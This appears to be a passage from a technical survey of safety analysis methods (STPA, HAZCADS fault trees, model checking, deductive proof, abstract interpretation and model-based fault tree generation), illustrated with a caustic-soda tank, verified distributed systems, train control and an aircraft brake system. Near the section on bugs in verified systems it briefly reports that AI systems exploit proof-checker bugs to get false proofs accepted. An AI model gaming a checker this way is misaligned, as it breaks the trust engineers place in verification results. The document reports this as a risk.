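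Hecht also challenged the idea that an accident can happen without a failure. If failure means departing from requirements, he argued, then when a part meets a bad requirement, the system has still failed to meet a higher one. John Thomas, an STPA specialist on EPRI's team, answered that requirements can be wrong at any level. Hecht's definition works for Mars Polar Lander, where the software specification left out a rule that the system requirements contained. It would also let an engineer call the tank's overflow a system failure, but the new label wouldn't make an analyst working from a parts list any more likely to find it.

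Thomas later wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson and was lead author on *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021). A small group of specialists has therefore supplied much of the nuclear industry's advice on STPA as well as much of the research. That is normal for a young method, but it makes outside trials more valuable. EPRI's team included one initial sceptic, the control engineer Bruce Geddes, who decided after a few days at an MIT workshop that he could probably learn the method with some help.

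### How much work it takes

Turner and colleagues, who assessed the methods in EPRI's study for use in cyber security, describe analyzing each control action as tedious when the system is complex. The tank needed eight combinations for one command, but a controller with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024, and a plant has many controllers. Analysts can often rule out many combinations at once, such as all those in which the tank isn't full, but somebody has to check that this is safe.

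FMEA has the same problem. Torok mentioned 1,000-page FMEAs and guessed that starting from the plant's important functions might reduce one to about 100 pages. The committee's chairman, Charles Brown, recalled that when a design in the US Navy's nuclear programme cost too much, vendors wanted to drop the FMEA first. The extra time STPA takes is therefore a weaker objection if the team can use its results to shorten another analysis. Turner and colleagues suggest pairing STPA with a fault tree to limit its scope and with a component FMEA to cover single failures, which STPA doesn't normally examine one at a time.

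Language models could do some of the tedious work, such as drafting a table of commands and contexts from a written description, which is largely a text task. The trials described here would be poor tests of them. Counting hazards or requirements favors long lists, which a model can produce easily. Engineers would then have to discard the irrelevant rows, and might become less attentive to the few that mattered. Researchers have also published analyses of train doors and collision avoidance, so a model could score well on those systems by repeating published results. A fair test would use an unpublished design with planted flaws, and would measure the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours engineers spent checking.

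### HAZCADS: unsafe commands in a fault tree

EPRI concluded that no single method was enough for digital systems. With Sandia National Laboratories, it developed a combination of STPA and fault trees called Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS). The analysts collect the design documents, draw the control structure and list the hazardous control actions, as in STPA. They also build an ordinary fault tree of the hardware and add each hazardous control action beside the equipment it affects. Under "valve fails open", for example, they add "controller sends the open command when it isn't needed" and "controller doesn't send the close command when it is needed". Then they find the minimal cut sets and sort them by whether they contain hardware failures, control actions or both.

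Williams and Clark demonstrated the method on a notional feedwater system for a nuclear plant. The system carries heat away from the reactor through two steam generators, either of which is enough, so the top event is the loss of both. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets and the extended one had 256:

| Contents of the cut set | Number |
|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 |
| Hardware failures and control actions | 120 |
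| Control actions only | 100 |

The extension kept the ordinary tree's 36 hardware cut sets and added the 100 in the last row, which are ways of losing both generators with no broken hardware.

The figures are exactly what one would get if each generator could be lost through any of six hardware failures or ten control actions. Any of the 16 events for one generator can then combine with any of the 16 for the other, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. Of these, 6 × 6 = 36 are hardware only, 10 × 10 = 100 are control actions only, and the other 120 are mixed. On this reading, the count rose about sevenfold because the analysts added 20 events to the tree and each can pair with any event for the other generator, so the increase doesn't mean the extended analysis is seven times better.

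The total therefore depends on how finely the analysts describe each command. If they split one control action on each side into "late" and "very late", the count would rise to 17 × 17 = 289 with no change to the plant. The count can also rise when the plant becomes safer. A third generator that could do the job alone would make a complete loss less likely, but its own 16 events would raise the number of cut sets to 4,096.

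Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so operators concerned about this hazard could concentrate protection on the other ten. Those eight may still matter for other hazards. In a second demonstration, Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, analysed a laboratory rig with a pump, a valve and a cooling tank that must not drain. The cooling fan's controller did not affect the water level, but it would matter for a hazard involving temperature.

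The most useful finding of the two demonstrations was that a fault in one device, or an attacker who gained control of it, could drain the rig's tank. The rig's ordinary tree had seven basic events, and the tank drained only if two of them occurred together, one that stopped the pump and one that left the valve open. The extended tree had 30 events and 176 cut sets, and in 18 of these both events were commands from the same device, either the operators' computer or a network switch. An engineer who saw two events in each of those 18 cut sets might have thought the rig had a layer of protection that it lacked.

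HAZCADS can overlook a similar weakness because it leaves out the last step of STPA, the search for causes. Williams and Clark argue that a fault tree needs to include what a controller might do wrong, but not every reason why. This keeps the tree manageable. But if both steam generators' controllers run the same program, one programming error could make both issue a hazardous command at once, and the tree would show the commands as two separate events. Analysts have to look for such common causes themselves before they can treat the need for two hazardous commands as a safeguard.

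### Commands without probabilities

STPA does not produce probabilities, and adding its results to a fault tree does not supply them. Williams and Clark did not try to quantify the feedwater cut sets. For the laboratory rig, they gave every control action a probability of 1 only so that the software could pick out the cut sets that contained a control action. If that value were read as an estimate, the tank would be certain to drain.

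Leaving the numbers out is reasonable when engineers have no data for them, and it avoids the false precision of multiplying FMEA scores. But it makes priorities harder to set. Sulaman and colleagues count the lack of any risk ranking as a weakness of STPA compared with FMEA. A team with 100 cut sets and money to fix ten can start with those that need only one device to misbehave, or those with the worst consequences, but neither rule accounts for how often the event is likely to happen. One way to fill the gap is to estimate software failure probabilities from data on human error, as Bao and colleagues attempted, with the uncertainties already described.

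The problem is most serious in nuclear power, where the risk assessment of a whole plant needs a number for every event. In 2025, analysts tried STPA on the backup cooling system for the refuelling pool at Loviisa, a nuclear plant in Finland, and compared the results with the plant's existing risk model. Using STPA alone, they identified all the hazard scenarios that had previously required several methods, including FMEA and human reliability analysis. STPA also helped specialists from different fields discuss the results, but fitting it into the plant's probabilistic risk assessment would take further work.

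## What formal verification proves and what it assumes

An STPA team can find the tank's calibration problem with a table of commands and contexts, but the table doesn't show how the system moves between contexts. Having both sensors under calibration while the pump runs matters only if some sequence of events leads to that state. Formal verification also covers these sequences, and can either find one that ends in an overflow or prove that no sequence of any length does.

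### A model, a property and a proof

Formal verification requires a model M of the system, a property P that the system should have, and a proof that every behaviour of M satisfies P. Logicians write this result as M ⊨ P. *Model Checking*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes M as a graph whose nodes are the system's possible states and whose arrows are the possible steps between them. A behaviour is a path through this graph. The proof has to cover every path, whereas a test follows only one at a time.

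Engineers often write P in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "at some point", and ¬ means "not". For the tank, "never overflow" is

G ¬overflow.

This is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A controller that never starts the pump also satisfies it, so the tank needs a liveness property as well, which requires that something good eventually happens. "Whenever the level is normal, the pump will run sooner or later" is

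G (normal → F pump on).

### Checking the tank by hand

Suppose the tank has three levels: normal, high (at the sensors) and overflow. The pump is on or off, and each sensor is either in service or under calibration. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Four rules determine the steps between them:

- The level can rise while the pump is on and fall while it is off.
- A technician can start or finish calibrating either sensor.
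- The controller stops the pump when the stop rule is true and runs it when the rule is false.
- If the pump needs to stop or start, the controller acts before anything else happens.

The model assumes that both sensors, the relay and the pump always work. The tank designers' rule covers when to stop the pump but not when to restart it, so even this small model needs an added restart condition. Here, the controller restarts the pump as soon as the rule no longer requires a stop.

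The search starts with a normal level, the pump on and both sensors in service. It lists every state that the system can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. Within three steps it finds 12 states, including the first, and none is an overflow. The fourth step reaches one:

| Step | Event | Level | Sensors under calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start, with the pump on | Normal | None |
| 1 | Technician starts calibrating A | Normal | A |
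| 2 | Technician starts calibrating B | Normal | A and B |
| 3 | Level rises; controller ignores both readings | High | A and B |
| 4 | Level rises again | Overflow | A and B |

A sequence like this, which ends in a violation of the property, is a *counterexample*. Clarke and his co-authors call counterexamples invaluable for debugging, and some engineers use model checking only to get them.

The search can also test a repair. One remedy from the STPA analysis was to block a second calibration while the pump is running. In this model, that isn't enough. The tank fills and the controller stops the pump. The technicians then start calibrating both sensors, which the new rule allows because the pump is off. With neither sensor in service, the stop rule becomes false, and the controller restarts the pump while the tank is full. This counterexample takes six steps, and a team could easily miss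 it in a meeting.

A stricter rule allows only one sensor under calibration at any time, whether or not the pump is running. That leaves 18 possible states, of which the search reaches 12 before it stops finding new ones:

| Level and pump | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Normal, on | A calibration starts or finishes, or the level rises to high |
| High, on | The controller stops the pump |
| High, off | A calibration starts or finishes, or the level falls to normal |
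| Normal, off | The controller restarts the pump |

Each row covers three states: no sensor under calibration, only A, and only B. No step in the table leads to an overflow, so the property holds for sequences of any length.

The result depends on the fourth rule of the model. Without it, the level could rise from normal to high and then to overflow before the controller reacted, even with both sensors in service. The search proves that the tank can't overflow if only one sensor at a time is under calibration and the controller stops the pump before the level rises further.

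### Model checking and state explosion

Model checking automates this search. An engineer supplies a model and a temporal formula, and the tool either confirms the formula or returns a counterexample. The main human work is building the model, which can be useful in itself. The tool presented in *Specula* (2026) builds models of existing software and checks them. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 49 of them while reading the code and building the models. By publication, developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them.

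The typical failure is *state explosion*, in which the model has too many states to search. Each added part multiplies the number of states, as in dynamic fault trees. Four copies of the tank have 24⁴, or 331,776, states, and ten have about 6 × 10¹³. Clarke and colleagues considered listing states one by one adequate for models with about a million states. Larger models need a more compact representation, such as the binary decision diagrams that fault tree programs also use. With these, researchers checked some systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later some with more than 10¹²⁰.

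Other techniques skip redundant work. Since sensors A and B are interchangeable, a checker that has explored "A first, then B" doesn't need to explore "B first, then A". Donaldson (2026) explains in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, a personal account of two decades in the field, that such savings depend on the system's structure. This technique doesn't help if the system has no symmetry.

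Bounded model checking avoids an exhaustive search by looking only for counterexamples of up to k steps. Clarke and colleagues mention a tool of this kind that found a 37-step bug in 69 seconds in a circuit with 9,510 latches, each storing one bit. But if an engineer had set k to 3 for the original tank, the tool would have found nothing wrong. A clean result covers only the first k steps unless someone also shows that, if any counterexample exists, there is one of at most k steps.

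### Deductive proof and missing invariants

In a deductive proof, an engineer reasons from the rules of the system instead of examining each of its states. The input is a program or model, a property, and usually some intermediate claims. The output is a proof that a computer can check line by line. This method works even if the number of states is infinite, as it would be if the tank's level were a real number.

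Most such proofs depend on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. "The tank has not overflowed" doesn't work as the invariant because it can be true when the level is high, the pump is on and both sensors are under calibration. From that state, the tank may overflow at the next step. The new calibration rule makes this state unreachable, but the invariant doesn't include that fact, so the proof fails although the design is safe.

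The proof works with the stronger invariant that the tank has not overflowed and at most one sensor is under calibration. This is true at the start, and the calibration rule keeps the second part true. The first part could become false only if the level rose from high while the pump was on. But at least one sensor would then be in service and reading high, so the controller would stop the pump before the tank overflowed. The same proof would work with a thousand levels below the sensors, whereas a search would have to check every one.

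Finding the invariant is usually the hard part, and a failed proof may not show whether the design is wrong or the invariant is too weak. Proofs can also be far longer than the programs they verify. Donaldson cites seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and a proof of about 165,000 lines. Some tools leave the routine steps to automatic solvers, but these can be unstable. Renaming a variable can make a working proof fail, even though the logic hasn't changed.

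Language models have made formal proofs much easier to write. Donaldson found that the best models of late 2025 were far better at this than earlier ones, and he used one for a sizeable proof in Lean, a language he had never used. In Lean, a separate program checks every step, so an engineer doesn't need to trust the model that wrote the proof. The engineer still needs to read the theorem, because a correct proof of the wrong statement passes the same check.

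### Abstract interpretation and false alarms

Abstract interpretation works directly on the program and needs little or no annotation. An analyser runs the program on approximate values, such as "between 0 and 100", chosen to include everything the real program could do. If the approximation contains no error, neither does the program. An error in the approximation may be real, or it may be a false alarm caused by the approximation.

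An analyser can raise a false alarm about the repaired tank if it records the possible values of each calibration flag separately. It records that A may be under calibration and that B may be, so it allows for both at once and warns of an overflow that the new rule prevents. To avoid the false alarm, it would have to record how the two flags are related, which takes more computation.

École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* describes a tool that looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero or reading beyond the end of an array. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Astrée's developers tailored it to control software and excluded programs that use recursion or allocate memory while running. In 2003, it analysed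 132,000 lines of flight control code for the Airbus A340 in 80 minutes and proved that the code had no run-time errors, with no false alarms. For other programs, Souyris and Delmas, who both worked at Airbus, insist in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that engineers must eliminate the few remaining false alarms.

The tank's original program could pass this analysis, because ignoring two sensors isn't a run-time error. Astrée's users can add their own conditions to the code, but someone has to think of them first.

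### What the proof leaves open

A proof that the tank can't overflow doesn't show that overflow is the right hazard to check. Caustic soda could also leak from a hose or splash a technician who removes a sensor. Sifakis points out that software can check a set of requirements for contradictions, but that experts don't agree on what would make the set complete. Commercial pressure can also weaken the property being proved. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if a proof fails shortly before a release, an organisation may relax the specification until the proof succeeds. This is hard to detect because it looks like engineering judgement, so the article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

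The model also has to match the physical system. If the rim is 20 centimetres above the sensors and the level rises by 2 centimetres a second, the plant has ten seconds to stop the flow. Those ten seconds have to cover the delays in the sensor, controller and relay, and the time it takes for liquid still in the pipe to run out. If someone later installs a pump that is three times as fast, the tank may overflow even though nobody has changed the program or the proof. The model also leaves out component faults. If B sticks low while A is under calibration, the tank overflows despite the new rule. Engineers can add faults to a model, but they have to decide which ones.

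Comparing the model with the real system can correct mistakes in either. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026), researchers model-checked a payment program and identified seven gaps. They reclassified one after an experiment with a real test environment. Others were clearly real, because in actual runs the program recorded charges of $16.80 against orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid.

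Engineers can leave details of the surroundings open so that a model depends less on one guess about them. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues verify a drone's mission without fixing the positions of obstacles and no-fly zones. Their tool searches all arrangements within set limits for one that makes the mission fail. If it finds none, the result covers every arrangement within those limits but none outside them.

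A proof about a program also depends on whatever runs the program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the kernel developers' assumptions: the hardware works as described, about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state, and devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. On some processors, the developers no longer have to trust the compiler, because another tool verifies its output. They don't regard the list as a weakness, since reviewing a few specific assumptions is much easier than reviewing thousands of lines of code. But they accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

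The tank's proof also assumes that a technician will notify the controller before disconnecting a sensor. If the technician forgets, the controller treats the sensor as in service, although it can no longer detect the liquid.

### Bugs in verified systems

To find out where verified software goes wrong, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months reading code and running tests, and found 16 bugs:

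| System | Shim layer | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Its bugs came from wrong assumptions about them. For example, Chapar's verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a type of connection that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

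One bug in Verdi appeared in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The listing function was logically correct, but the proof didn't cover its memory use.

The specification bugs did not cause errors in the existing servers, but they would have let faulty servers pass verification. IronFleet's program discarded repeated requests, as most users would expect, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. A user who needed the feature could still have wrongly assumed that the verification covered it.

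The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. When the program that searches for proofs crashed, the tool read the message "0 errors", stopped reading before the crash report, and accepted any code it had been given, whether or not it was correct.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for them. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified distributed systems, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals for the two groups, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.

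Later cases are mostly similar. The kirancodes.me article *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test of a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. In 105 million runs with varied inputs, the tester found no memory errors in the verified code. The tester did find one in the unverified software that runs Lean programs, and another input crashed an unverified part of the library.

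The evidence from cryptography is less reassuring. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified libraries. Nine were in unverified code, but four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Bhargavan, who helped develop one of the libraries, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had found a bug in its verified code, but he wrote this in February and Kobeissi last revised his paper in June. Bhargavan also reports that his team had to correct an older library's specification twice in nine years, and that users more often found bugs in its small unverified part.

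Even a proof checker can accept a false proof. In July 2026, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), Lean's checker and an independent one both accepted it, and it took three days for another user to trace the error to a bug in Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof, which used an option that requires users to trust Lean's compiler as well as its checker. Lean's developers fixed the faults behind that proof within five days.

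seL4's developers, who use a different checker, think wrong assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than a faulty checker. That is probably still right for honest mistakes. It is less safe when an AI system searches for anything that the checker will accept. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more false proofs because AI systems are so good at exploiting such bugs.

### Two different questions

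Hazard analysis identifies what must not happen, and a proof shows whether the design prevents it. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the proofs worked where the stated requirements and assumptions were right. The bugs came from missing requirements, false assumptions and faulty tools.

An FMEA of the network and disk might have exposed several of the false assumptions. Its rows would typically include "message lost", "message duplicated" and "computer stops while writing to disk", and each of these failures triggered at least one of the bugs. But an FMEA would have been a poor way to show that the protocol handled every order of messages correctly, which the proofs did well.

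### Could proof replace hazard analysis?

Proof cannot entirely replace hazard analysis, because someone must name a hazard before anyone can prove that a system avoids it. Railway engineers use proof to replace only part of the analysis, the search for causes. They name a few accidents, such as collision and derailment, and try to prove that the system prevents them, using the attempt to discover everything that could cause them.

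Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *System level formal verification*, describe how their company, ClearSy, formally verified automated train control on New York's line 7. The team looked for sequences of events that would end in a collision and, for each one, identified the part of the design that prevented it or an assumption that ruled it out. They then wrote the argument mathematically and had a computer check it. They also listed every assumption in plain English in a "book of assumptions", along with the kind of expert who could confirm it. About half of the work was reasoning in ordinary language with the designers, before any formal modelling.

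This is very close to hazard analysis, and it has an advantage over FMEA and fault trees. A team that finishes a fault tree can't be sure that it has included every cause, but if the proof succeeds, the trains can't collide as long as all the listed assumptions hold.

The method also addresses Leveson's main complaint about FMEA and fault trees. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) describes a similar proof for trains on the Paris metro. The operator buys subsystems from different suppliers, and the railway could be unsafe even if every subsystem met its requirements. The proof therefore starts from the subsystems' requirements and shows that together they prevent the accidents. For each assumption, the team also describes an accident that could happen if that assumption were false.

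Stating assumptions precisely can reveal hazards that nobody had identified. In one of Sabatier and Burdy's examples, a controller cancels a train's route. The signal turns red, and after a delay the switches beyond it unlock, unless track equipment detects that the train has passed the signal. The argument that this is safe rests on the assumptions that the driver can see the signal until the train passes it and that detection starts at the same point. In reality, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and detection starts slightly after it. A train stopped in between could set off again over unlocked switches, because its driver never saw the red light and the equipment never detected the train.

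ClearSy's *A world first* (2025) argues that after such a proof, engineers only need to establish that each component has the properties assumed for it. This is true for the accidents the proof covers, but establishing those properties can be difficult. The New York proof assumes that two wheels with speed sensors, one with brakes and one without, never slip at the same time. Mathematics can't show how often both slip at once, so engineers need measurements and failure data. The Paris proof assumes that the existing signalling system is safe, so someone has to justify that separately. The Paris team also had to read every source document in case one described a function that bypassed the mechanisms in the model.

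The list of accidents must also come from outside the proof. Sabatier and Burdy acknowledge that passengers could be injured in ways their proof does not cover, such as fire, smoke or electrocution. ClearSy's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc* therefore calls the New York proof "an element for the safety assessment".

Proof could therefore replace much of fault tree analysis once someone has chosen the top event, particularly for accidents caused by a design's logic. It is less able to replace the search for top events, and it doesn't supply failure rates. Railways suit the method because engineers have had almost two centuries to learn how fatal train accidents happen. Designers of a new kind of robot don't have a comparable list of known hazards, so they need to search broadly for them before they know what to prove.

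## Deriving fault trees and failure tables from formal models

The proof that the corrected tank can't overflow assumed that both sensors always work. The fault tree covered stuck sensors but depended on an analyst's reading of the design. Model-based safety analysis combines the two approaches. Engineers start with a model of the system's normal behaviour, add the ways its parts can fail, and state the unwanted event. A tool then searches the enlarged model for every minimal cut set and can fill in an FMEA table from the same model.

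### Adding faults to the tank

Under the corrected rule, only one sensor may be under calibration at a time. To add a fault, which is called fault injection, an engineer gives sensor A a new variable, "A stuck low", which starts as false and can become true at any step. When it is true, A never reads high. Otherwise A behaves as before. Sensor B gets a matching variable, and the controller's rule doesn't change.

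Calibration is not a fault, so the engineer has to decide how the tool should treat it. If the tool lists only faults, it reports "A stuck low" and "B stuck low" as two single points of failure, because either can cause an overflow if the other sensor happens to be under calibration. If the tool also tracks calibrations as events, it reports three minimal cut sets:

- A stuck low and B stuck low
- A stuck low while B is under calibration
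- B stuck low while A is under calibration

These are three of the four terms that appeared when the fault tree included calibration. The fourth, both sensors under calibration, is missing because the new rule prevents it.

Suppose each sensor is under calibration 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, independently of whether the other is stuck. With the earlier probability of 10⁻³ for a stuck sensor, the two calibration cases add

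2 × 10⁻³ × 0.005 = 10⁻⁵.

Leaving common causes aside, the hand-drawn tree gave a total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the new total of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ is nearly twice as high. If calibration takes only one hour per sensor per year, as in the fault tree example, the two cases add less than 2%. The tool finds both cases either way, but the team needs the maintenance schedule to know whether they matter.

To produce an FMEA, the tool allows one fault at a time and checks which unwanted events can follow. The hand-filled table listed the effect of a stuck sensor A as "none, because B still stops the pump". The computed row would list a possible overflow and a sequence of steps in which a technician starts calibrating B. The tool can report only effects that someone has defined, so "tank does not fill" would need its own property.

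### Finding every cut set

The tank has four events to combine (two faults and two calibrations), which makes 16 combinations, and a tool could simply try them all. A system with 261 possible faults has about 9.7 billion combinations of exactly five. Tools therefore use the model checker to guide the search, roughly as follows:

1. Ask whether the unwanted event can occur with any faults allowed. If it can, the counterexample contains a set of faults that is sufficient.
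2. Remove faults from the set one at a time, checking whether the event can still occur, until every remaining fault is necessary. The result is a minimal cut set.
3. Exclude that set and every larger set that contains it, then search again.
4. Stop when the model checker proves that no remaining combination can cause the event.

The proof in the last step is the main advantage over drawing a tree by hand, because it shows that the list is complete for the model. Tools can also search fault combinations in order of size, starting with single faults, then pairs. If the search runs out of time, the engineers still have a complete list of the combinations up to a known size.

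The third step assumes that an extra fault never prevents the event, much like the "No Miracles" rule for hand-drawn trees. xSAP, one of the main tools, can also analyse systems where this assumption is false, according to a report for the US aviation regulator, *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020).

### What engineers put into the tools and get out

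Sharvia and colleagues divide the tools into two broad groups. In the first, engineers describe how each component responds to failures. For the tank's controller, they might write "stop command missing if the controller is dead, or if neither sensor reads high". The tool follows the connections between components and combines these statements into a fault tree. This works early in a project, when few details exist. However, the calibration problem appears in the tree only if an engineer includes it in a statement.

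In the second group, engineers describe what each component normally does and how its faults change that, and the tool works out the consequences. It can find the calibration problem without engineers having to point it out. However, the search can run into state explosion, and the tool typically needs a detailed design model, which may not be available until changes are already expensive.

| Tool or language | What engineers supply | What they get |
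|---|---|---|
| HiP-HOPS | A block diagram, with failure statements for each component | Linked fault trees, minimal cut sets, and an FMEA that includes combinations of failures |
| AADL with its error annex | A description of the hardware and software, with error states for each component and rules for how errors spread | Fault trees, or stochastic Petri nets for calculating probabilities |
| AltaRica | A separate safety model of each component's states, events and flows | Fault trees, Markov models and simulations |
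| xSAP | A model of normal behaviour, with faults chosen from a library | Minimal cut sets, fault trees with probabilities, FMEA tables and common-cause analysis |
| COMPASS | One model of normal and faulty behaviour, in a language similar to AADL | Formal verification results and fault trees |

Engineers can also run some of these analyses without leaving their design software. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) describes a design environment that runs xSAP and displays the resulting fault tree in a panel.

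Accounts of HiP-HOPS conflict. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the analyst must supply the whole logical expression for each top event, so the tree contains no new information. Sharvia and colleagues describe a tool that builds the tree from statements about individual components and the connections between them. Sharvia and colleagues are probably right, since their university developed the tool. But a weaker form of Wilkinson's objection still applies. HiP-HOPS has no description of what a component does when it works, so it can't detect a mistaken statement about how the component fails.

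### Order and repair

A minimal cut set doesn't record the order of its events or any repairs between them. Probabilistic model checking can account for both. Engineers attach a probability or a rate to each step of the model, including repairs, and the tool calculates the probability of the unwanted event within a given time, or the average time until it occurs. Dynamic fault trees have special gates for some kinds of order, but a probabilistic model lets engineers describe the states and steps directly.

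The tank's FMEA recommended an alarm for when the two sensors disagree. To see what it would achieve, let λ be the rate at which each sensor sticks and μ the rate at which technicians repair a stuck one. Let T₀ be the average time until both are stuck, starting with both working, and T₁ the same time starting with one already stuck. Then

T₀ = 1/(2λ) + T₁

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)] × T₀.

In the first equation, the wait for the first failure is 1/(2λ) because either sensor can stick. In the second, the next event is either a second failure or a repair, and a repair takes the system back to the start. The solution is

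T₀ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²).

Suppose each sensor sticks once in 500 years. If nobody notices a stuck sensor until the next yearly calibration, it stays stuck for about six months on average, so μ is 2 per year and T₀ is about 250,000 years. If the alarm leads to a repair in one week on average, μ is 52 per year and T₀ is about 6.5 million years.

The alarm appears well worth adding, but the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If 10% of failures disable both sensors at once, as in the common-cause example, both stick together about once in 5,000 years. The alarm would hardly change that figure, because the readings of two stuck sensors agree. If a tool's model included these rates but omitted the shared cause, its result would be wrong even if the calculation were accurate.

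The order of failures matters in systems that exclude faulty parts. Five computers that decide by majority vote can survive two simultaneous failures. If they also exclude each faulty computer as it fails, they can survive three failures in sequence, because the last two good computers outvote the third faulty one. A static fault tree has the same three basic events whether the three failures are simultaneous or sequential. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many designers wrongly use fault trees for such systems, which need Markov models. A faulty part must also stay excluded until someone repairs it. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a 2005 incident near Perth, involving a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777, as a case where a faulty part did not stay excluded.

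Engineers can sometimes use the same model to prove properties and calculate probabilities. Sharvia and colleagues describe SAML, a language whose models can be translated for either an ordinary model checker or PRISM, a probabilistic one. But engineers still have to supply PRISM with failure rates, and for software they have no better source of these than fault tree analysts do.

### An aircraft wheel brake system

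In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues tested model-based analysis on a much larger example, the brake system in SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*. The SAE document shows how to apply the aviation industry's development guidelines, using an imaginary airliner that carries 300 to 350 passengers and has eight braked wheels.

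In normal operation, a computer controls the brakes through the "green" hydraulic circuit. If that circuit loses pressure, a selector valve switches to the "blue" circuit, which the pilots' pedals control mechanically. If the blue circuit's pump also fails, an accumulator supplies the brakes with stored hydraulic pressure.

AIR6110 develops the system through four designs. The first has one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. The second adds backups for both. The third replaces the two control units with a single unit that has two channels, which is cheaper and easier to maintain. The fourth corrects a problem in the hydraulics, partly by moving the accumulator from downstream to upstream of the selector valve.

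The researchers modelled all four designs. For example, a valve lets pressure through if and only if it receives a command and there is pressure at its inlet. One of its faults sets the outlet pressure to zero, with a probability of 3.25 × 10⁻⁶. The model of the fourth design had 169 components, 304 properties to check and 261 possible faults.

Their most important finding was that the accumulator in the second design was downstream of the selector valve, so a fault in it could apply the brakes without a command. AIR6110 reports this problem only in the third design. The comparison that led from the second design to the third therefore started from a design whose flaw nobody had noticed. Bozzano and colleagues added a fifth design, combining the second's control system with the fourth's hydraulics, to show that engineers could have fixed the problem earlier.

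This is a modest success, because the informal process also found the flaw, one design later. On a real aircraft, finding the flaw earlier could avoid a lot of redesign, but the study doesn't show that it would otherwise have reached service.

Checking the fourth design without faults took 57 minutes with binary decision diagrams and under three minutes with IC3, a newer algorithm. It took 31 seconds when the researchers checked each component against its own requirements and then checked that these requirements together implied the system's. Dividing the check this way for the first design increased the time from about one minute to 24.

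The fault trees took longer. Of 3,150 attempts, 3,089 finished and 61 reached the ten-hour limit. The number of attempts comes from 15 unwanted events, five designs, seven selections of faults and six limits on the size of a cut set, so it represents 75 separate safety questions asked in 42 ways each. For the fourth design with all its faults, the tool found these numbers of minimal cut sets:

| Unwanted event | 1 fault | 2 faults | 3 faults | 4 faults | 5 faults |
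|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking | 0 | 6 | 627 | 629 | Timed out |
| Unwanted braking of all wheels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8,729 |
| Unwanted braking with all wheels locked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetected unwanted braking of one wheel | 9 | 12 | 2,596 | 0 | 0 |

Only the search in the last row finished without a size limit. The row of zeros therefore shows only that no combination of up to five faults locks all the wheels. The calculated probability of losing all braking, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, is also a lower bound, although combinations of five or more independent faults would probably add little.

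The calculated probability of unwanted braking of one wheel was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, while AIR6110 requires the event to be "extremely improbable" during takeoff. The two can't be compared directly because the researchers left the phase of flight out of the model. An engineer would have to add it to certify the brakes.

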